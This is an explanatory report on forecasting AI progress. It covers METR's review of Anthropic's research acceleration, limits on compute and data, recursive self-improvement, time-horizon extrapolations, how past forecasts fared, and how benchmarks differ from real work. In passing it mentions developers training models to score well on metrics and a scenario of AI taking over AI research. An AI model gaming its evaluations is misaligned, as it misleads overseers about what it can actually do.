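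AI may also improve at a different pace on ordinary work than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's trend predicted. This result covers only four months at one company, but it is a reason not to apply a benchmark's doubling time directly to a business.

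### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about the current pace comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR reviewed at the company's invitation from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development during the review.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the access Anthropic gave it. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, counts of code changes, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

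Progress on Anthropic's index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gives a lower estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the estimates differ because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. People who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

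The statistical interval covers only the uncertainty in the slope of the index. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not be surprising. A year's progress would equal about 16 months at the old pace if the multiple were 1.3, and three years if it were 3.

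METR was confident that growth in training computation had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration, though computation kept growing and could still have contributed to progress. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, a simple division would attribute about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase to AI and 0.2 to everything else. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, so AI's share has probably grown since then.

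The 80% figure has much weaker support than the acceleration itself. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and rarely made important contributions alone, although there were signs that this would change soon.

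Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the full report of about 100 pages that METR gave it. METR could still state its overall conclusions freely. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

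METR also had doubts that would have remained even with full publication. Infobae reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. On the other hand, further automation of research could make the estimate too low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR criticised Anthropic's public risk report from August for understating the acceleration under way.

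The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors that it might meet this definition imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already has. That reading is reasonable, but METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, and its interval includes values above and below two.

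### Growing inputs and other explanations

A company can also make faster progress by spending more on it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano accept that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They also fit an economic model of AI improving itself and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

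For example, if a developer triples its research spending and its models improve twice as fast, each point on the index costs 50% more. The developer's progress will slow if its budget stops growing. Some sceptical replies to METR went further. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, cites the observation that Anthropic's spending on computation seems to have grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

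METR's finding about training computation only partly answers this. A developer also uses computation for experiments and for running the AI agents that help its staff, and it can hire more people. METR lists causes other than AI among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Credit is also hard to divide. If Anthropic pays for ten times as many agents and they find better training methods, an economist may attribute the gain to spending while METR attributes it to AI. Both descriptions can be correct, but they lead to different forecasts, because gains from more capable agents can continue on the same budget, while gains that require ever more spending end when the money runs short.

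Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists further possibilities, including a one-time jump, a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning, and developers training models to do well on the metrics. METR's data can't rule out a one-time jump, because one year is too short to show whether a faster pace will last. But a jump at Mythos alone fits poorly with the results of unreleased models, which stayed on the faster trend for months afterwards.

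### What could slow progress

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computation or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because it had changed its view of the limits several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so outsiders have to rely on rougher evidence.

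The supply of computing power is the clearest physical limit. Two more years of fivefold annual growth would make the largest training runs 25 times as large, and factories would have to make the chips and power companies supply the electricity. A shortage would raise the price of computation, but so would better algorithms, by making each chip more valuable. Todd thought that prices might be trending up, and saw this as a possible sign that algorithms were improving rapidly relative to the supply of chips.

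Money also sets a limit. If the cost of the largest run tripled each year, a $1 billion run would grow to $81 billion after four years. Investors were still willing to pay in November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest public share offering ever. It is less certain that customers will eventually cover the cost. Overcoming Bias argues that revenue has levelled off far below what would justify current spending. Todd had earlier found that revenue was accelerating, mainly because of Anthropic, but expected that Anthropic's growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

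Better algorithms can compensate for scarce chips, but nobody knows precisely how fast they are improving. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of two to six times a year. At those rates, a developer could match an old result after two years with between 1/4 and 1/36 of the original computation. Combined with fivefold annual growth in computation itself, the effective size of the largest runs grows 10 to 30 times a year. After two years, the low and high estimates of algorithmic progress differ ninefold, which is more than the difference between the two horizon forecasts for December 2027. METR saw Anthropic's internal records of algorithmic efficiency, but the public did not, so METR's report does little to narrow the range for other forecasters.

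Data could become scarce in a different way. Windows on Theory compares today's models to students who have mostly learned what other people already know from textbooks. Scientists and inventors have to collect new observations. If models need to do the same, they will have to wait for laboratory results or for the consequences of decisions, and extra computation will not make a six-month trial finish sooner. Even in AI research, an agent that can propose a hundred new training methods in an afternoon still needs the chips and time to train models with them and find out which ones work.

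These slow steps are examples of what the economists Jones and Tonetti call weak links. In their model, automation speeds up economic growth only gradually, because the tasks people still do limit total output. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a research project ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before. The project then takes 28% of its original time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only five times as fast.

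More agents would not remove such a limit. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel. He finds that they solve more problems in a given time, but that their advantage on harder problems often diminishes very quickly. He acknowledges that the data are sparse and that developers may find better ways to divide the work.

### AI doing AI research

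The strongest reason to expect faster progress is that AI may help build better AI, which then helps even more. Recursive self-improvement is the point at which AI can design and develop its own successor without human help. METR's study found something short of that, since Anthropic's staff still directed the research.

Code is the easiest part of this contribution to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, which is hard to verify when AI writes the code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

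Even a correct figure for individual researchers would not give the pace of the whole company. Estimates of how much faster staff would have to work to double overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses fivefold, and says another forecasting group's model implies about eightfold. Anthropic's own estimate implied something like fortyfold. Anthropic's staff reported 12-fold productivity in October, which is more than enough to double the company's pace by the first two estimates but far too little by the third. METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, which would fit the lower estimates if staff had exaggerated their productivity. But this finding can't show which estimate is right, partly because AI was not the only cause of the faster pace.

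Narayanan separates four steps that people often combine: giving a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, and making faster progress. Each step may happen without the next. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code. They release products somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their users are much better off. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, so he expects no sudden jump when AI can do every defined task. METR's result is evidence against the strongest form of this argument, since Anthropic's measured progress sped up while people still directed the work. It is weaker evidence about gains outside easily scored tasks, which is Narayanan's main concern.

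Whether the feedback keeps growing depends partly on how long each round takes, where a round is AI improving the research that then improves AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this length the generation time. Suppose each round makes the next model twice as capable by some measure. If every round takes six months, capability grows exponentially. If the gains also get larger each round, growth can be faster than exponential. Some models of an intelligence explosion predict that capability will grow towards infinity at a fixed date, but this can happen only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs and experiments that take weeks prevent that, but growth could still be very rapid.

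Forecasts of full automation therefore differ by years. A simple eight-parameter model from February 2026, summarised in METR's *Notes*, put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. After the November study, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra drew a similar conclusion about superintelligence if the acceleration compounds. That condition assumes much more than METR found, since a pace that doubled once and then stayed constant would fit the published index just as well.

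### Adding a change of pace to the forecast

To include a possible change, a forecaster can divide the period into stages, count the doublings in each one and add them together. If the doubling time is D1 for a period t1 and D2 for a period t2, then

H = H0 × 2^(t1/D1 + t2/D2)

The table applies this to the 22 months from February 2026, starting from 12 hours. Any change of pace happens halfway through, in January 2027.

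| Assumed doubling time | Number of doublings | Horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 3.1 | 106 hours |
| 131 days, then 7 months | 4.1 | 210 hours |
| 131 days throughout | 5.1 | 420 hours |
| 131 days, then 65 days | 7.7 | 2,400 hours |
| 65 days throughout | 10.2 | 14,000 hours |

The last row shows the time horizon if METR's doubled pace applied directly to it. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which was already part of the faster trend, so the doubled pace would halve the 131-day doubling time. The result, about seven years of full-time work, depends on fragile assumptions. It assumes that a point on Anthropic's index always corresponds to the same number of doublings in the horizon, which there is reason to doubt because Nguyen and Fithian found that some tenfold gains are much easier than others.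 It also assumes that one company's unreleased models represent what customers will be able to use.

With only the two historical doubling times, the starting value contributed the most uncertainty. Allowing for a change of pace reverses this. The longest horizon in the full table is more than 130 times the shortest, so the pace now matters about ten times as much as the starting value. Someone who considers the last two rows very unlikely can use the narrower range, but should say how unlikely, because even a 10% chance of a 2,400-hour horizon could change a two-year plan.

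New measurements should eventually rule out some of the rows. The two historical doubling times give horizons of about 58 and 158 hours for June 2027, so a test would need to distinguish between values that differ by a factor of less than three. The interval around METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was much wider than that, and METR's task suite became unreliable above 16 hours. Unless the longer tasks in METR's November update produce much narrower intervals, the company in the example may have to renew its plans before anyone can tell which pace AI progress is following.

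## Checking forecasters against what happened

A company that can't tell which trend AI progress is following may turn to human forecasters, who can allow for things a trend line can't, such as a chip shortage, a new law or an untried training method. Many of the forecasts they made between 2020 and early 2026 can now be checked against what happened.

### Four kinds of forecast

Survey organisers ask researchers who have published at leading AI conferences for the year by which some milestone is as likely as not to have been reached, and report the median answer. These dates are hard to score because they allow an even chance that the milestone comes earlier. If the median is 2050, arrival in 2045 would be no surprise, but 2026 would be a bad miss.

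Forecasting panels answer questions with a fixed date and a rule for settling them, such as the best score on a named benchmark at the end of the year. Many panels include superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Panellists often give probabilities, which are easier to score. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 2% scores 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

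A scenario is a story about how AI will develop that gives dates for events. Its authors choose which events to predict, and anyone can later compare the predicted dates with the actual ones.

Company leaders make predictions in interviews and essays, usually without defining their terms precisely enough to settle whether a prediction came true. Whoever scores these predictions has to decide which remarks count and what they meant. Leaders know about models the public hasn't seen, but they also benefit when investors are optimistic.

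### Mathematics and benchmark scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who wrote an account of it with the institute, describes 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts, who spent four months in a four-stage process of discussion. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares with the forecasts. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

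| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Their low expectations of AI therefore did not come from a general distrust of new technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

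AI researchers did no better on mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares later events with a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The work took 88 hours and thousands of agents running in parallel, according to *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (The Straits Times, 2026). Few people had predicted such a result. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December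 2027.

Even forecasters who are surveyed every month can underestimate AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. This was again above average, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

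A survey by the website AI Digest produced much better forecasts. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, whom it recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI lists the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
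| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

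The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but about two-thirds of the entrants on the survey's leaderboard answered after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered earlier. The later respondents' success is evidence that people can forecast a benchmark a year ahead once scores have begun to rise, which is easier than predicting when the rise will start.

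These respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half, and those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

### Grading a scenario and a long-range model

The AI Futures Project published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its early predictions with events. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means that progress took twice as long as predicted. For example, the scenario had a leading company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, which by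 simple division is a pace of about a third.

Their overall figure in February 2026 was about 65%. In July they raised it to roughly 75%, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. These grades are useful, but they come from the scenario's own authors and depend on how the predictions are combined. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. The later update also dropped some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, where progress had been slow, so part of the rise may reflect a change in what they counted. A mistake in a published graph also affects the comparison. METR's 80% time horizon ran at 66% of the expected pace when measured against the curve first displayed, but at 104% against a central path from their model.

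Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* shows how one wrong input can distort a long-range forecast. She estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain, and when developers would have that much. Her central date was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was close on spending and on the price of computation. But she assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of computation about 30% more effective per year, and a later estimate was 200%. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies effectiveness by 3.7 and 200% growth multiplies it by 243, so her assumption made the five-year gain about 65 times too low. Cotra noted in the report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

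### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some predictions overestimated progress. *AI 2027* predicted that models would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated scores on this benchmark. Three AI Futures Project staff placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in that survey, but the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says each did worst on a question where they had expected faster progress than occurred.

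Forecasts about society more often overestimated the speed of change. *AI 2027* predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, but its authors have seen no sign of that. A few AI Digest respondents thought that more than 5% of Americans would soon name technology as the country's main problem, partly because they expected AI to disrupt the job market. The actual figure stayed below 1%. Todd reports no large effects on economic growth or employment so far. Most forecasters had expected none this early, though some had predicted rapid upheaval.

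Company leaders were also too optimistic, though Todd considers the error small. He estimates that events they expected in six months took six to eighteen. That is impressively close for predictions about a technology, but a delay of another year is a serious problem for a shop that has promised to move its refund clerks in six months.

### Did almost everyone expect too little?

Todd concludes that almost everyone, including himself, underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. He found superforecasters and the public furthest off, AI experts somewhat better, and company leaders slightly too optimistic. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his interval, and the other two were far too slow. He had expected a pace halfway between the long-run trend and the faster trend since 2024, but models kept improving at the faster pace.

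His conclusion is well supported for benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. For instance, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Revenue matters here because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. But only one of the quantities he scores measures how much people use AI at work. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They underestimated this figure by much less than they underestimated progress on FrontierMath, and it is weak evidence of how well the AI did those tasks.

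Checking forecasts before their target date also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. If models reach 94% in September, a forecast of 32% for December is already too low, but a forecast of 99% can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Todd's own median of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but it is too early to tell.

The misses are not independent either. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too, so one unexpected improvement can make a dozen forecasts wrong. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that follows forecasting research, reports that some experts therefore count the whole period as one large error and expect progress to fall back towards their forecasts. The record since 2022 makes this argument less convincing, because progress kept surprising forecasters in the same direction even after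 they had seen the earlier surprises. The correlation between misses is still a reason not to count twenty failed forecasts as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

Panellists have started to adjust their forecasts upward. LEAP asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Adding a fixed correction for past underestimates could overshoot, because the new forecasts already include some of that correction.

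### Intervals that are too narrow

A forecaster can be unbiased and still be overconfident. Suppose someone gives ten intervals, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer, and only five contain it. If some of the other five answers are above their intervals and some are below, the forecaster should widen the intervals. If all five are above, the forecaster should widen the intervals and move them up.

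Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, detected overconfidence in forecasts before anyone knew the answers. He asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 and requested a 90% interval for each. One question was what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%". If all the respondents had been well calibrated, about 90% of the intervals should have contained the answer, but the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected very rapid progress and among people who expected hardly any.

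Even a specialist's forecast can go out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that it was no longer very plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. She had given a 40% chance to results outside her interval, so one such result would not prove her overconfident. Her forecast may also be impossible to score, because METR's task suite can't reliably measure horizons that long.

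### Questions whose terms shift

Cotra's question had a clear meaning, but forecasts of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, often do not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions, from doing most economically valuable work to transforming society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for full automation of labour. Because both dates come from the same survey, the 69-year gap comes from the question asked. The RAND review describes high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming people at every task and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical person.

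Sarma and colleagues suggest separating three dates: when a capability first exists, when it reaches widely used products, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. None of these dates is quite what a shop needs to decide how closely to watch its refund agent, because the agent could become reliable at refunds long before AI can do every job, or remain unreliable long after AI can do most jobs.

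These differences help explain the distant dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It reports on a LEAP survey from April and May 2026, in which the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To meet the question's criteria, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A single occupation that fell short could delay the date by years. A footnote in the report describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

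Panellists also gave these dates on the assumption that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert put the probability of that at 80%. Multiplying the medians is only a rough guide, but it gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 20% chance by 2039 (80% of 25%). Without the assumption, the chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

The high bar is only part of the explanation. The panellists' record on mathematics suggests that they may again be expecting too little, but their short-range accuracy can't show whether they are. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100, so picking the best short-range forecasters would not have favoured either side of the long-range argument.

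### AI systems as forecasters

On 5 September 2026 a model became the first AI system to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth. These systems use general language models to read the news, gather data and work out how often similar events have happened before. Their developers can also test whether different instructions would have improved a model's forecasts by giving it only the information available on some past date.

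In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters on its own benchmark. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the difference was too small to detect statistically. It was written by a professional forecaster who works with one of the companies that build these AI systems. He compares tournament wins to exhibition results because the contests are not strict head-to-head tests, but accepts that AI forecasters are now hard for skilled people to beat.

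Nobody has shown that this skill extends to questions that take years to resolve, or to conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the unemployment rate. When the institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. AI systems also share the human bias about the future of AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One possible reason is that good forecasters start from how often something has happened in the past, which works badly for things that have never happened. According to the institute's researchers, telling a model to assume rapid progress doesn't help much, because the model raises all its AI estimates without working out what would follow. An AI forecast that agrees with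 a human panel about AI progress is therefore weak confirmation, since both may be making the same mistake.

### Combining trend, panel and scenario

For any quantity that people already measure, a planner should start with the trend. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of their forecasts beat a simple formula that extended recent changes, although taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This was partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, so the result doesn't justify ignoring everyone who doubts the trend.

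In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, the median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The longest such horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight would take 2.4 doublings. If the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, it would reach eight hours in March 2027 at 131 days per doubling, or in September 2027 at seven months per doubling. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was close to the panel's medians for the end of the year. The software company should take 2027 as its central estimate and use the panel's later dates for a slower case.

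When there is no trend to extend, as with AI doing an entire occupation, the panel's range of dates is the better starting point. The planner should use the whole range instead of the median alone, widen it to allow for overconfidence, and check that the panel's definition matches the decision.

A scenario is most useful for the order of events and for early signs that they are coming. Readers can adjust its dates by dividing the time remaining in the story by its graded pace, which is how fast real events have moved relative to the story. *AI 2027* now estimates its own pace at 70% to 90%, so an event it places 12 months ahead would take about 13 to 17 months. A company leader's "six months" should likewise be read as six to eighteen months.

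If the sources still disagree, averaging their dates is a mistake, because neither source considers the midpoint of 2027 and 2050 likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several plausible futures and choosing in advance which observations would trigger a change of plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves. The software company could hire for the central case, keep its contracts short enough that it could cope with the slower one, and change its plan when its own agents finish such a project.

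## Comparing benchmark scores with real work

A forecast of benchmark scores helps an employer only if gains on benchmarks carry over to ordinary work. People who expect rapid gains and people who expect problems to persist both accept that scores are rising quickly. Their main factual dispute is how much AI is also improving at jobs that involve missing information, other people and unwritten goals.

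### Why scores and work can differ

Most benchmark tasks are self-contained. The instructions include everything the model needs, and a program marks the result. Lee writes that workplace tasks connect to other tasks and often involve other people, that their goals may change halfway through, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. He expects these complications to matter more as models take on jobs that last weeks, partly because employers struggle to judge human workers on such jobs too.

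A benchmark version of the shop's refund task might give the agent a complaint, an order and a returns policy, then check that it refunds the right amount. At the real shop, the customer may refer to last week's phone call, and the warehouse manager may be the only person who knows that the whole batch of kettles was faulty. An agent could therefore score 98% on the benchmark and do much worse at the shop.

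Training may widen the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work, because reinforcement learning works best on problems a computer can check, and those are the easiest problems to put in a benchmark. Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress came from adding tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification, which suit programming better than most other work.

### Judging the finished work

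In August 2025, METR tested how much the scoring method matters by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed the code as the projects' maintainers would, and found none of it ready to use without changes. Much of it worked, but it lacked tests of its own, broke formatting rules or was hard to maintain.

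Eighteen tasks and one old model aren't enough to establish the size of the gap. In March 2026, METR asked project maintainers to review newer agents' solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Passing the tests was therefore still some evidence that a solution was usable, but a company that treated every pass as a finished job would have counted about twice as many finished jobs as it had.

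Benchmarks with neatly defined tasks don't fully reflect real work, even when human experts grade the results. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, from September 2025, covers 44 occupations, with tasks such as writing a police department's report on buying new rifles. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks, and expert graders compared the models' work with a person's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the human work, but models did less well in occupations where people have to work out what a client wants.

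A month later, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent succeeded at only 2.5% of projects. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and give no partial credit. They count a project as a success only if a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

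The two results show how much two reasonable measures of "real work" can differ, but they don't isolate the effect of judging whole projects. The freelance projects also took people about 29 hours on average, and many involved video, audio or 3D models, which agents of the time handled badly.

Scores on the harder measure have since risen very quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3% of the projects, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded at about 21%. On the log-odds scale, going from 2.5% to 41.3% is a gain of 3.3, and another gain of that size would take the score to about 95%. This is the best evidence that AI is improving at whole paid projects as well as at tidy test questions. But the best agent still fails on nearly six projects in ten, and the index leaves out jobs that require talking with a client or working in a team.

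### OpenAI's records of its own agents

AI companies can also measure how often agents complete the jobs their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, gives the first detailed monthly record of this kind. It covers sessions in which members of the company's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure and manage projects, gave work to coding agents.

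OpenAI used another AI agent, rather than people, to judge how long a person would have needed for the work in each session and whether it succeeded. The company left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

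The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because an agent can be capable of a three-day task with human direction and still fail at most shorter tasks without help.

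The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures in the table all come from the same OpenAI post, some of them as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broader than others and may overlap.

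| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
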